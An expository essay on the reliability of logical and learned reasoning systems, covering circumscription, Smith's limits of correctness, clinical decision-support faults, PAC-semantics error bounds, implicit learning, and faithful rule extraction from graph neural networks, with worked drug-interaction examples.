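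People understand the puzzle without such a list, and McCarthy wanted a logic that could do the same. Under his proposal, circumscription, the engine assumes that as few things are abnormal as the entries allow. It therefore concludes that the boat works unless the knowledge base implies otherwise. This makes the rule practical to write, but the engine assumes that any unrecorded obstacle is absent, which is the same risk that the closed-world assumption creates in the example of Ann's paracetamol.

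*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) gives a more everyday example. Suppose a company ordering refrigerators wants a contract so precise that it will be happy with anything that satisfies it. The contract can specify the temperature, power consumption, price and volume, but it probably won't include a requirement that the refrigerator not fling objects across the room when someone opens the door. It is also hard to avoid making the requirements too strict. If a customer puts a running toaster inside, the temperature leaves the permitted range even though nothing is wrong with the refrigerator. A human supplier uses common sense to fill in what the contract leaves out, but an inference engine has only the entries in its knowledge base.

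### Names that suggest too much

In a 1976 essay, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned colleagues about the names they gave to parts of their programs. Someone who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed that it understands, which is what they needed to show. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead, to see whether anyone would still believe that it understood something.

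In a hospital, a reader who assumes a familiar word has its usual meaning is more often at risk than the researchers McDermott worried would fool themselves. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compares how three databases grade the same 107 interactions. Micromedex grades 65 of them as major, Drugs.com 24, and Lexicomp 17. A hospital with the rule "block every major interaction" would block nearly four times as many with Micromedex as with Lexicomp, even though the rule's wording would be the same. The disagreement is even sharper in the multiple sclerosis comparison, where MediQ grades as mild 110 interactions that another reference, Stockley's, grades as severe.

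SNOMED CT has this problem too. Rector and colleagues list among its faults terms whose supposedly full names don't specify enough, and they write that clinicians "may not realize the implications of what they are saying". A doctor chooses a term by its name, but software acts on its definition, so a doctor who recorded an injured artery in the foot also recorded an injured abdomen.

### The moon over Greenland

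On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated that many Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat didn't believe the warning. The system was new, international tension was not especially high, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had detected its own signals reflected from the rising moon.

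Smith opens his paper with this incident and argues that a proof of the software's correctness would not have prevented it. Designers start from a simplified picture of the world, which he calls a model, though not in the logician's sense. They use that picture to write both the program and a specification of what it should do. A correctness proof shows that the program meets the specification. At Thule the picture left out the moon, so a specification would probably not have mentioned it, and the program could have met the specification anyway.

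Errors of this kind also occur in simple programs. Smith describes a program that takes a number C and must find A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. This provably meets the specification, but the programmer wanted 2 and 7. The programmer then adds that neither A nor B may be 1, and the program can now return −1 and −14. Smith thinks such proofs establish "relative consistency" rather than "correctness", since they show only that two formal descriptions are consistent with each other.

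Soundness guarantees true conclusions only if the entries are true, and no derivation can show that they are true in the intended interpretation. Logic has a precise theory of how sentences relate to interpretations, but Smith says we have no comparable theory of how a model relates to the world. A simulation doesn't solve this problem, because its designers also build it from a model, and it will leave out the rising moon if they don't think to include it.

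How much this matters depends on the subject. Smith expects models to do better where the objects and relations are regular and well defined, as in a warehouse inventory. Amazon's access policies are an even better fit because they create the permissions they describe. Medicine is much less regular and well defined. Smith also grants that trying to prove a program correct is useful, since it forces people to spell out their assumptions and they often notice mistakes in the process.

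### Correcting the entries

Defenders of explicit knowledge have a good reply to Smith. People can test the entries against the world and correct them one at a time, even though nobody can prove that the entries fit it. Rector and colleagues' work on SNOMED CT supports this. They traced anomalies to their source, changed the faulty entries, and reran the classifier to confirm that each change had the intended effects and no others. Because the editors had reused patterns, correcting one root error would usually repair similar errors elsewhere. The study took less than three person-months with awkward tools, and the team estimated that a small group could check the core list thoroughly in under two years.

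Finding the faults is harder than correcting them. Rector's team found the misplaced artery without reading the entries in order. They advise starting with important diagnoses and checking what the classifier concludes about them, because a clinician can see at once that a foot injury doesn't belong under the abdomen. Reviewers can then use justifications to trace the absurd conclusion back to the bad entry. This works well for absurd conclusions, but when a conclusion is missing, there is no justification to inspect.

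The hospital cases show the same difference. Users reported the flood of aspirin suggestions almost at once, although finding the cause took several weeks. The amiodarone fault lasted more than three years and was found by luck. In the survey, 24 of the 29 officers had learned of malfunctions from users and only nine from ongoing testing, which suggests that missing alerts are under-counted. None of the officers was totally confident that their hospital would catch every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 had little or no confidence.

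Testing each rule separately might not have caught the amiodarone fault either. A test written in 2008 with an imaginary patient on drug 40 would have kept passing, because the reminder would still have appeared for that patient. The rule contained the code 40 explicitly, so on the day the code changed, a search for every rule that used it would have found the problem. Wright and colleagues recommend tools that trace the effects of a code change in this way, and continuous monitoring of how often each alert appears. Such a search works only if there is an entry to find, so it could not have helped at Thule, where the designers had not allowed for the moon at all.

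## How errors add up when the rules are learned from data

The staff at Brigham and Women's wrote their reminder rules by hand, but a program can learn rules by finding patterns that hold in nearly all past records. This eases the qualification problem, because the program can count a rule's exceptions without anyone having to list them. But a learned rule that holds for 999 patients in 1,000 is, strictly speaking, false, and soundness guarantees a conclusion only if it follows from true entries. Learned rules still support a weaker guarantee, which each imperfect premise in a proof weakens further.

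### Rules that hold in most situations

Leslie Valiant introduced PAC-semantics in *Robust logics* (2000). PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the name of his earlier theory of learning from examples. The semantics assumes that situations arise at random from a fixed distribution, which need not be known. In a hospital, a situation could be one patient's visit, with a truth value for every simple fact about it. A sentence is (1−ε)-valid if it is true in at least a fraction 1−ε of situations, so a rule that fails for one visit in 1,000 is 99.9%-valid.

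The inference engine doesn't have to change. Brendan Juba (2012), in *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, proves that ordinary logical reasoning carries over in the following sense:

If the premises ψ₁, …, ψₖ entail φ, and each ψᵢ is (1−εᵢ)-valid under the same distribution, then φ is (1−ε′)-valid, where ε′ = ε₁ + … + εₖ.

Entailment means that φ is true whenever all the premises are true, so whenever φ is false, at least one premise is false. The probability that φ is false is therefore at most the probability that at least one premise is false. That probability is at most ε₁ + … + εₖ, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances (the union bound). The proof does not assume that errors in the premises are independent.

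Suppose a proof uses twelve premises, each with ε = 0.001. The errors add up to 0.012, so the conclusion holds in at least 98.8% of situations. The number of steps doesn't affect this bound, because a sound step adds no error. Facts count as premises too, so if the hospital's list of who takes warfarin is wrong for 1% of patients, the error bound for every conclusion that relies on the list increases by 0.01.

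Entries that the proof doesn't use don't add to the conclusion's error bound, which matters for large knowledge bases. With 1,500 rules at ε = 0.001, the errors add up to 1.5, so the theorem's lower bound on the probability that all the rules hold at once is −0.5, which is uninformative. There might be no patient for whom every rule is true. Yet a conclusion that depends on twelve of those rules is still at least 98.8%-valid. If it has several justifications, the one with the smallest sum of errors sets the bound.

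### How far the bound can be improved

Juba also shows that nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about the distribution. Suppose none of the premises follows from the others, and their allowed errors ε₁, …, εₖ add up to less than 1. Then for each premise i there is a possible situation in which only that premise fails. If each of these situations has probability εᵢ, and a situation in which every premise holds has the remaining probability, then each premise has its allowed error and all the premises hold together with probability exactly 1 − (ε₁ + … + εₖ).

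In a hospital with 1,000 visits, the worst case is that twelve different visits each break one of the twelve rules, so all twelve hold together at 98.8% of visits. If a single visit broke all twelve, they would hold together at 99.9%. If the rules failed independently, the figure would be 0.999¹², or about 98.8%, which is hardly better than the worst case. Whether failures are independent matters much more for 1,500 rules. These would all hold together at 99.9% of visits if they all failed at the same visit, at about 22% if they failed independently, and at none if every visit broke at least one rule.

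The result is about whether all the premises are true at once, but a conclusion can be true even when one of its premises is false. For example, if the record of Ann's warfarin is wrong, the warning about ibuprofen is still true as long as she has an ulcer. A designer can't rely on this without evidence of how often it happens.

### What one error in a million would take

A figure of 98.8% is too low for many safety decisions. Suppose a hospital wants a conclusion to be wrong in fewer than one situation in a million, and the proof uses ten premises. If the allowed error is split equally among the premises, each must be wrong in fewer than one situation in ten million.

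Establishing that takes a great deal of data. A rule with error ε gets through n independent examples without a failure with probability (1−ε)ⁿ, which is about e⁻ⁿᵋ and drops to 5% when nε is about 3. After n examples without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that ε is at most 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that ε is at most 10⁻⁷ requires about 30 million failure-free examples per premise. The 95% applies to each premise separately. To be 95% confident in all ten bounds at once, the hospital would need about 53 million failure-free examples for each.

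Testing the premises together takes fewer records than testing each one separately. If every record shows whether all ten premises hold, three million records without a failure are enough to bound their joint error at one in a million. But the evidence for different premises often comes from different sources. A trial may show what a drug does to clotting, while only the pharmacy's records show who takes it. In that case, no single set of records is enough to test the whole proof.

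### Rare conditions

Validity is an average over all situations, and the dangerous ones may be a small fraction of them. If a condition C, such as taking warfarin, has probability p, then the probability that a rule fails given C is the probability that it fails and C holds, divided by p. A rule that fails with probability at most ε overall can therefore fail with probability as high as ε/p when C holds, up to a maximum of 1.

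Suppose 1% of a hospital's patients take warfarin, and a program learns the rule that ibuprofen is safe for everyone. If ibuprofen were unsafe for exactly the patients on warfarin, the rule would be 99%-valid but wrong for every patient the check was meant to protect. A test on randomly chosen patients would show 99% accuracy. To keep errors among warfarin patients below 1%, the hospital would need an overall error below 0.01%, or a separate test on those patients, which would take far fewer records. Even a conclusion that meets the one-in-a-million target could be wrong for 1% of the patients with a condition that affects one person in 10,000.

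This problem is especially hard to see in if-then rules, because logic counts such a rule as true whenever its if-part is false. If a disease affects one patient in 10,000, the rule "patients with this disease can safely have this drug" is at least 99.99%-valid even if the drug kills every patient who has the disease. A reviewer therefore needs to know how often a rule holds when its if-part is true, which the overall validity doesn't show.

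### A change in the distribution

The guarantee applies only to situations from the distribution that supplied the examples. If the hospital installs the same ibuprofen rule in a clinic where everybody takes warfarin, the rule's error rises from 1% to 100%. A learned version of the amiodarone reminder would have had the same problem. Records from before November 2009 would have supported a rule about drug code 40 but provided no evidence about patients with the new code.

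People can also change the distribution by using the system. Doctors who avoid giving ibuprofen to frail patients leave few records of how it affects them. A program may learn from those records that the drug rarely causes harm, and doctors who rely on its advice may then start prescribing it to frail patients.

If no event has become more probable by more than τ, the error of a conclusion rises by at most τ. Using this bound requires knowing τ, which can't be determined from the old examples.

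### Rules that sometimes fail and entries that are always wrong

A knowledge base can be 99% correct in two different ways. In the first, every entry is wrong for 1% of patients, so a conclusion drawn from twelve entries is wrong for at most 12% of patients. In the second, 99% of the entries are always true and 1% are always false, such as an entry that lists paracetamol as an NSAID. If each proof used twelve premises picked at random, about 11% of proofs would contain a false entry (1 − 0.99¹²).

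The percentages are close, but the consequences differ. In the knowledge base with false entries, 89% of the proofs reach conclusions that are right for every patient, while the conclusions of the other 11% may be wrong for every patient. The union bound gives no useful limit on the error of a conclusion that depends on a false entry, because that entry alone has ε = 1. The premises of real proofs also aren't chosen at random. A single faulty anatomy entry in SNOMED CT affected every diagnosis that depended on it.

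The faults also need different tests. An entry that is always false fails the first time someone compares it with the facts, and correcting it removes the error permanently. A rule that fails in 1% of situations has a better than one-in-three chance of getting through 100 records without a failure. Even when a test finds a failure, the designer still has to work out what condition to add to the rule.

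### What completeness means for learned rules

An engine can derive everything its learned rules entail, but the user may not want that, because the rules only approximate the world. Michael (2014), in *Simultaneous Learning and Prediction*, therefore measures learned rules against the truth about each case. He calls their output sound when every value they fill in is correct, and complete when no value is missing, and reports both as percentages of cases. These properties differ from the soundness and completeness of an engine.

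His example is a medical record with seven numbers, of which the third and sixth are missing. One rule computes the third number from the fifth and seventh, and another computes the sixth from the third and fifth. If a doctor applies both rules to the original record, the first correctly gives 5, and the second gives nothing because the third number is missing. If the doctor enters the 5 before applying the second rule, that rule gives 3 for the sixth number. The record is then complete, but the sixth number should be −7.

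The second rule was already false for this patient, but it applied only because chaining supplied its input. So a program that chains learned rules naively can fill in more values and get more of them wrong. Michael proves that in some natural settings, a program that alternates between learning rules and applying them does better than one that keeps the two apart, so he does not conclude that programs should avoid chaining.

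### Answering queries without writing the rules down

Khardon and Roth (1994), in *Learning to Reason*, questioned whether a program needs to produce a knowledge base at all. They proposed judging it by how well it answers queries after it has learned from the world. This can make both learning and reasoning easier. They gave an algorithm for a class of languages where efficient reasoning from a conventional knowledge base is not available, and another for a class that nobody knew how to learn in the conventional sense. For learners that see only part of each situation, Khardon and Roth (1999), in *Learning to Reason with a Restricted View*, found a trade-off between the range of queries the learner is sure to answer correctly, what it has to learn, and how much it is helped by outside information.

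Reasoning is necessary here because the records leave out some facts. If every record were complete, a program could evaluate the query in each one and count how often it was true. If the records contained no facts at all, the program could only derive what the written rules entail. Juba's 2012 paper deals with the cases in between, and illustrates them with an aviary. We know that its birds fly unless they are penguins, and that penguins eat fish. At feeding time we see that most of the birds don't eat fish, so we can infer that most of them fly, even though we haven't seen any of them flying.

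For each example, Juba's algorithm puts the visible facts into the written rules and the query, simplifies them, and searches for a short proof of what remains. Suppose 95 of 100 birds don't eat the fish. For each of those, the algorithm proves that the bird isn't a penguin and therefore flies. It finds no proof for the other five, which may or may not fly. This supports the claim that at least about 95% of the birds fly. Juba calls the learning implicit because the algorithm uses the regularity "birds here don't eat fish" without writing it down.

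The guarantee has two halves, with a margin γ between them and a small probability δ of error:

- If the query follows from the written rules in fewer than a fraction 1−ε−γ of situations, in the sense that "if the rules hold, so does the query" is true there, the algorithm rejects it.
- If the query has a short proof from the written rules together with some unwritten premises, and the examples show all those premises to be true at least a fraction 1−ε+γ of the time, the algorithm accepts it.

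The first half corresponds to soundness and the second to a limited form of completeness. Between the two thresholds, either answer is possible. With γ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the algorithm needs about 15,000 examples, however many unwritten premises the proof uses. The premises' separate errors don't add up, because each example tests all the premises together. But the number of examples grows with 1/γ², so a margin of one in a million would take about 1.5 trillion examples.

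Even with unlimited examples, the algorithm can miss true conclusions. The proof has to be short enough to find, and the examples have to "witness" the premises, meaning that a program can tell they are true by simple evaluation of the visible facts. A record showing that Ann takes warfarin witnesses "Ann takes warfarin or apixaban", even if it doesn't mention apixaban. Juba considered a more generous standard that would count a premise if it were true whatever the missing facts were. Checking that is intractable for some kinds of formula, and he proves that any workable standard must be one that a program can check efficiently.

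In return, the method can use premises that are only mostly true. Such premises are notoriously hard for a learning program to find and write down, even when they are simple conjunctions.

### Rules about everyone, and rules with probabilities

Juba's first results covered only propositional logic, or domains small enough to spell out every case. *Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic* (Belle and Juba, 2019) extended them to rules about infinitely many objects. No finite record can show that a rule holds for all of them. But names that appear in neither the knowledge base nor the query are logically interchangeable, so an example only needs to witness the rule for the names that do appear, plus at least as many arbitrary extra names as the largest number of variables in any one rule.

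Their algorithm estimates how often the query holds. With high probability, the estimate is at most γ above the true frequency, which they describe as a soundness guarantee, and at most γ below how often the examples witness premises that would complete a proof. Queries must be about named individuals, so a query can be about whether ibuprofen is unsafe for Ann, but not whether it is unsafe for everyone on warfarin. A faster version limits how many times the engine may reason by cases. Each extra level of cases lets it reach more conclusions but raises the exponent in the bound on its running time.

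Belle and Juba also helped to extend implicit learning to arithmetic. *Learning Implicitly with Noisy Data in Linear Arithmetic* (Rader, Mocanu and colleagues, 2020) allows for imprecise measurements, given as intervals, and reports the first experiments in a field that had been purely theoretical. On benchmark optimisation problems, the implicit method clearly outperformed one that represented the constraints explicitly.

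The knowledge base can also contain statements about probability. *Lifted Relational Probabilistic Inference via Implicit Learning* (Ge, Juba and colleagues, 2026) combines such statements with incomplete rules and partly hidden examples, and answers queries in polynomial time. To show that an average can't exceed some limit, the method assumes that it does and looks for a contradiction. The contradiction is an algebraic sum that equals −1, although no part of it could be negative if the assumptions held. Any such sum proves that no probability distribution fits the assumptions. The search is complete only for sums built from polynomials up to a fixed degree, so it can miss contradictions that need a higher degree.

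Adding probabilities required more care with names, so Ge and colleagues keep the chosen names fixed across all examples when they estimate an average. For example, to estimate the chance that a lottery ticket wins, a program has to follow the same ticket through every draw. If it could pick a new ticket for each draw, it might pick the winner each time and conclude that tickets always win.

This logic could also improve on the union bound, which is the best available only when nothing more is known about the distribution. A designer who knows how often two premises fail together can state that as a constraint, and the engine may then derive a tighter bound.

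### Getting the rules back

Implicit learning makes a knowledge base much harder to inspect, because the program can produce a proof for each example but not a list of the general rules it relied on. Juba later acknowledged that this may not be enough for human oversight. *Query-driven PAC-Learning for Reasoning* (Juba, 2019) describes a variant that returns the rules. It works backwards from the query. Whenever it reaches a statement that would help to complete the proof, it checks whether any example contradicts the statement, and if none does, it adds the statement to the knowledge base. The user gets an ordinary proof with its learned premises written out, and with high probability those premises are all true at once in at least a fraction 1−ε of situations.

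Accepting any premise that no example contradicts is risky when failures are hard to see. Juba's theorem assumes that when a premise is false, the records show it to be false at least a fraction η of the time. The number of examples needed grows with 1/η. Survey respondents with certain diseases may decline to answer questions about them, and a patient who bleeds after taking a painkiller may go to another hospital. If such cases never appear in the records, η is zero and more data will not help.

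A stricter version accepts a premise only if every example shows it to be true. This version doesn't need the assumption about η. A premise with error above ε passes all m examples with probability below (1−ε)ᵐ. The rule of three uses the same calculation, but here the program has searched through many possible proofs, and some could pass by luck. Allowing for every proof of up to 1,000 bits raises the requirement from about 3/ε examples to about 700/ε. A hospital can avoid most of that increase by testing the finished rules on fresh records.

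Explicit rules are also harder to find than implicit ones. Suppose about half the patients in a clinic take warfarin and the rest take apixaban, and the knowledge base states that either drug makes ibuprofen unsafe. The implicit method proves the warning for every record. A query-driven program that can learn only simple facts fails, because neither "the patient takes warfarin" nor "the patient takes apixaban" is true of every patient. It would need to be able to learn "the patient takes warfarin or apixaban". The implicit method can also use premises that have exceptions, while the query-driven one is guaranteed to find a proof only if there are suitable premises without exceptions.

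But once the premises are explicit, a program can check them again in each new case. Juba's example is a filter for a program that crashes or misbehaves when a number grows too large to store. The known facts are the program's code and exact rules for how it computes, and the query is that no number overflows. The learner looks for a condition on the input that guarantees no overflow and that held for nearly all the harmless inputs in the training data. The filter then tests each new input and blocks any that doesn't meet the condition.

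This is an approve-if-proved rule, and it puts the learned part where its errors do least harm. An input that passes can't cause an overflow, because the proof uses only exact rules and a condition the filter has just confirmed. If the distribution changes, the filter may block more harmless inputs, but it still won't let a dangerous one through. A hospital could do the same with premises it can check at the bedside, such as whether Ann still takes warfarin, but not with a learned rule about what a drug will do to her, since nobody can observe that before she takes it.

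## Rules extracted from trained networks

Juba's query-driven learner looks for rules from the start. A neural network learns weights instead, but researchers can try to extract rules from it after training, either to run in place of the network or to explain what it does. If the rules describe the network correctly, people could inspect them as they would a knowledge base, but the rules could still be false. D'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, treats extraction as an attempt to make sense of the network, and calls representing the real world a much harder task.

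### Faithful to the network, and complete for it

Given the same set of facts D, a network predicts the facts N(D) and a set of rules derives the facts R(D) in one round.

- The rules are faithful to the network if R(D) ⊆ N(D) for every D. They derive only what the network predicts.
- The rules are complete for the network if N(D) ⊆ R(D) for every D. They derive everything the network predicts.

Most papers call a faithful rule "sound", and some use "faithful" only for rule sets that are also complete. Using "sound" only for inference procedures is clearer, because a sound engine that applies a faithful rule can still reach a false conclusion.

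*Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Alice has a fever, which can indicate flu or tuberculosis, and she has been in contact with Bob, who has flu. A network predicts that Alice has flu. The rule "a patient with a symptom of a disease has that disease" would explain this prediction, but it also derives that Alice has tuberculosis, which the network doesn't predict, so the rule is not faithful. A rule that also requires contact with someone who has the disease derives only that she has flu. If no extracted rule derived the flu, the set of rules would be incomplete and the prediction would remain unexplained.

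Both definitions cover every possible set of facts. Fidelity, a common but weaker standard, measures how closely the rules approximate the network. D'Avila Garcez argues that even an approximate set of rules prevents the errors that accumulate in a network's own arithmetic over long chains of reasoning. But errors in the rules themselves can still add up, as with any learned rules.

### Why extra facts upset a graph network

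Most of the theorems concern networks that fill gaps in knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph is a set of simple facts drawn as a diagram, with a node for each thing and a labelled arrow for each relation. A graph neural network gives each node a list of numbers, which at the start record its known properties. Each layer of the network then updates the list v of every node from the lists u of its neighbours:

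new v = σ(b + A·v + Σ_c B_c · Σ u)

The inner sum runs over the neighbours connected to the node by relation c. Training sets the weights in A and B_c and the constants in b, while σ is a fixed function that never decreases, such as ReLU. After the last layer, the network predicts a property for a node if the corresponding number reaches a threshold.

Take a toy network with one layer that predicts whether a patient is at high risk of bleeding. It gives one point for taking warfarin and one for each NSAID the patient takes, and predicts HighRisk at two points. Ann takes warfarin and ibuprofen, so she scores two. These two rules are faithful to the network and together complete for it:

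- TakesWarfarin(p) ∧ Takes(p, d) ∧ NSAID(d) → HighRisk(p)
- Takes(p, d) ∧ NSAID(d) ∧ Takes(p, e) ∧ NSAID(e) ∧ d ≠ e → HighRisk(p)

The condition d ≠ e is necessary because the network counts drugs. Without it, the engine could use ibuprofen for both d and e, and derive a high risk for someone who takes only ibuprofen.

Now suppose training also produces a weight of −1 for each drug that protects the stomach. If Ann takes one, her score drops to one and the network no longer predicts high risk. The rule about warfarin still derives HighRisk(ann), because extra facts never remove a conclusion in Datalog, so the rule is no longer faithful. No other Datalog rule for HighRisk can be faithful either, because we can take a patient who meets its conditions and add stomach-protecting drugs until the score falls below two.

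The negative weight may be medically correct, since such a drug can reduce the danger. But plain Datalog cannot describe a network whose predictions can be withdrawn.

### Checking a candidate rule

In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) look for the parts of a network whose values cannot fall when facts are added. Each position in a node's list of numbers is a channel, and each channel in the last layer corresponds to one property the network can predict. A channel is safe if negative weights have no influence on it in any layer, because adding facts can then only raise its value or leave it unchanged. A finer analysis also accepts some channels with negative weights, because multiplying a negative weight by a number that can only fall gives a product that can only rise.

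For a rule that concludes a property with a safe channel, a few runs of the network settle whether the rule is faithful. For the warfarin rule and the original toy network, the check goes as follows:

1. Invent as many names as the rule has variables. The rule has p and d, so take the names a and b.
2. Put a for p and b for d. The rule's conditions become the facts TakesWarfarin(a), Takes(a, b) and NSAID(b).
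3. Give the network those facts and nothing else. It scores a at two and predicts HighRisk(a), as the rule requires.
4. Repeat with the same name for both variables, which gives TakesWarfarin(a), Takes(a, a) and NSAID(a). No patient is a drug, but nothing in the rule excludes it. The network again predicts HighRisk(a).

The remaining substitutions only swap the names, so the rule is faithful. Any set of facts the rule applies to contains a renamed copy of one of the two test sets. The network's score doesn't depend on names, and adding facts can't lower it. The method is similar to the earlier check with an invented drug x and patient y, but with a network in place of the rules.

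If we drop the condition about warfarin, the network scores *a* at only one and predicts nothing. The shorter rule is therefore not faithful, and the test facts are a counterexample that anyone can rerun.

Some networks have only safe channels by design. Networks in one such class have no negative weights and combine neighbours' values by adding them up or taking the largest. *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023) proves that each network in this class is equivalent to a Datalog program with inequalities.

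### Accurate networks without a single faithful rule

Morris and colleagues tested a version of R-GCN, a popular graph network, that sums over neighbours. They planted rules in the datasets so that they would know what the network should learn. The original data came from WordNet, a database of relations between English words, and Freebase, a collection of general facts. A program applied simple rules to this data, such as "if R holds between x and y, so does S", and added the resulting facts. The network then had to tell true facts from false ones, most of which were made by replacing the relation in a fact with a random one.

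R-GCN did this with between 92% and 99.7% accuracy on the six datasets whose planted rules had no exceptions. Yet no Datalog rule was faithful to any of the trained networks, not even the planted rules behind most of the examples. The proof works like the argument about stomach-protecting drugs. A random search found, for every output channel, a pattern of extra facts that could push the channel's value below any threshold if repeated often enough, which rules out every rule for that channel.

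They then trained the networks again, setting every negative weight to zero after each step. On the dataset where R-GCN had reached 99.66% accuracy, the new accuracy was 99.67%, and 98% of the planted rules were now faithful. On one Freebase dataset, accuracy rose from 92.2% to 97.5%, though only 54% of the planted rules were faithful. Removing negative weights does little harm to accuracy when the patterns in the data have no exceptions.

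When some patterns do have exceptions, the cost is large. Another dataset mixed simple planted rules with rules of the form "if R holds between x and y, and S does not hold between y and anything, then T holds between x and y". Morris and colleagues trained a series of networks in which they set small weights to zero until a chosen share of the output channels could no longer fall when facts were added:

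| Output channels that cannot fall | Accuracy | Simple planted rules that are faithful |
|---|---|---|
| no requirement (ordinary R-GCN) | 89.0% | 0% |
| more than 0% | 79.5% | 0% |
| more than 25% | 71.1% | 8% |
| more than 50% | 69.6% | 30% |
| all (no negative weights) | 66.9% | 52% |

A network without negative weights can't represent rules with exceptions, such as "X unless Y". On a similar dataset, such a network found 85% of the true facts, but only 59% of its predictions were correct, which suggests that it had learned the rules without their exceptions.

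The result for ordinary R-GCN is less serious than it may sound, because a rule fails the test if even one set of facts defeats it, however unrealistic. A patient who takes fifty stomach-protecting drugs counts as much as a patient who takes one, and the proof doesn't show which kind of case defeats a given rule. A planted rule might agree with the network on nearly every realistic record. Morris and colleagues name relaxed definitions as future work. A version of PAC-semantics would be a natural candidate, since it would measure how often a rule and the network disagree on records from a given distribution. But the experiments show that 99.66% accuracy on a test set is no evidence that a network follows a rule in all cases.

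### Rules that misdescribe Neural-LP and DRUM

Some networks have a built-in procedure for printing rules. *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (2017) introduced Neural-LP, which learns rules and a confidence for each by adjusting weights, as other networks do. *DRUM* (2019) presented a successor. In its evaluation, people read down each system's list of rules until they found one that looked wrong, and they got further down DRUM's lists. Neural-LP's highly ranked rules included the false rule that if B is A's brother, then B is A's son.

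That comparison tests the rules against what people know about families, so it cannot show whether either system uses those rules to make its predictions. *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik) found that the rules Neural-LP prints can derive facts the network doesn't predict and can miss facts it does predict. On standard benchmarks, the rules derived only a fraction of the network's predictions.

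Rules extracted from a network can be unfaithful or incomplete when the network counts. Wang and colleagues describe a small DRUM network that predicts flu for Alice only if she has been in contact with at least two flu patients. Each contact adds 1 to the score, and the threshold is 1.5. The extraction procedure gives a confidence of 1 to the rule "anyone who has been in contact with a flu patient has flu". With a cutoff of 0.5, the procedure returns this rule, which is unfaithful because it predicts flu after a single contact and the network does not. With a cutoff of 1.5, it returns no rules, so the network's predictions are left unexplained. A high enough cutoff always makes the extracted rules faithful, but for this network no cutoff makes them both faithful and complete.

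Wang and colleagues solve this by extracting rules with inequalities, which can require two different contacts. Their general algorithm gives rules that are faithful and complete, but it can be slow, so they also propose restricted versions of DRUM from which extraction is practical. Tena Cucala and colleagues changed Neural-LP so that the number of matches no longer affects a prediction. Neural-LP's original extraction procedure then gives faithful and complete rules. The changed model performs similarly to the standard version on the benchmarks.

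### Networks that average

Many graph neural networks average over a node's neighbours instead of summing. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, show that removing negative weights is not enough for these networks, because a new neighbour can lower the average. One such network predicts a property for a node exactly when at least half of its neighbours have that property. No first-order formula expresses this condition, so no set of Datalog rules can be both faithful to the network and complete for it.

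Some rules can still be faithful, but only very crude ones. If the rule "anyone who takes warfarin and an NSAID is at high risk" is faithful to an averaging network without negative weights, it must hold for a patient who takes warfarin, ibuprofen and a thousand vitamin pills. With that many vitamins, the average is almost the same as it would be without the ibuprofen, but the network must still predict a high risk. The rule "anyone who takes warfarin and any other drug is at high risk" is therefore also faithful. Morris and Horrocks prove this for a broad class of rules whose conclusions still hold when new facts are added. If one of these rules is faithful, so are simpler rules that cover all its cases and mention only a thing's own properties and whether it has any neighbours of certain kinds.

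Researchers trained such networks on several datasets, including one about universities, where accuracy was 91.5%. The rules that passed the check included "everything is a publication". The network had apparently learned this because publications in that dataset have no incoming arrows, so it had nothing to identify them by. It had also learned the sensible rule that research assistants are graduate students, along with its unreasonable converse. On a dataset with planted symmetry rules, the networks scored 100% but had almost no faithful rules of the kind the check covers.

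For a single prediction, Morris and Horrocks can always construct a faithful rule by describing everything near the node it concerns. In the university data, these rules had 25 conditions on average, or 11 when they tried simpler rules first. One rule had 1,914 conditions, which makes it too long to be a useful explanation, though it is accurate.

### Networks that compare pairs

The networks in the 2024 experiments could predict a new relation only between two things that a known fact already linked. Many practical systems avoid this limit with a scoring function, which uses the final lists of any two nodes to compute how likely a relation between them is. Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025), in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, extend the check to such systems. Scoring functions that multiply and add can work without negative weights,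 but those that measure the distance between two lists can't because they have to subtract.

The effect on accuracy varied. With a function called RESCAL, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 88.6% on a WordNet dataset with planted rules, but rose from 58.8% to 91% on a Freebase benchmark.

A network can have many faithful rules and still make poor predictions. With another scoring function, NAM, 970 of the 980 possible rules with one condition were faithful on one benchmark. That network found every true fact in the test, but only 52% of its predictions were correct. It predicted nearly everything, and almost any rule is faithful to such a network.

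A scoring function can also force a network to follow false rules. The DistMult scoring function gives a pair of entities the same score in either order. If a network that uses it predicts that ibuprofen treats headaches, it must also predict that headaches treat ibuprofen.

### A faithful rule that is false

One of the rules that passed the check, for a RESCAL network trained on WordNet data, was:

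has_part(x, y) → hypernym(y, x)

A hypernym is a word for a broader category, as "animal" is for "dog". A car has a wheel as a part, so the rule implies that a wheel is a kind of car. If we read the relation in the other direction, the rule implies that a car is a kind of wheel, which is also false. The rule is faithful to the network, which will make this mistake whenever the data list one thing as part of another, whatever else the data contain. The misplaced foot artery in SNOMED CT came from a similar confusion.

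The training data may be partly responsible, since the experimenters had added the consequences of planted rules to WordNet. But Morris and colleagues also list odd rules from data without such additions. Under one rule from Freebase, every official language of a country is a place located in a county, and that county is the language itself.

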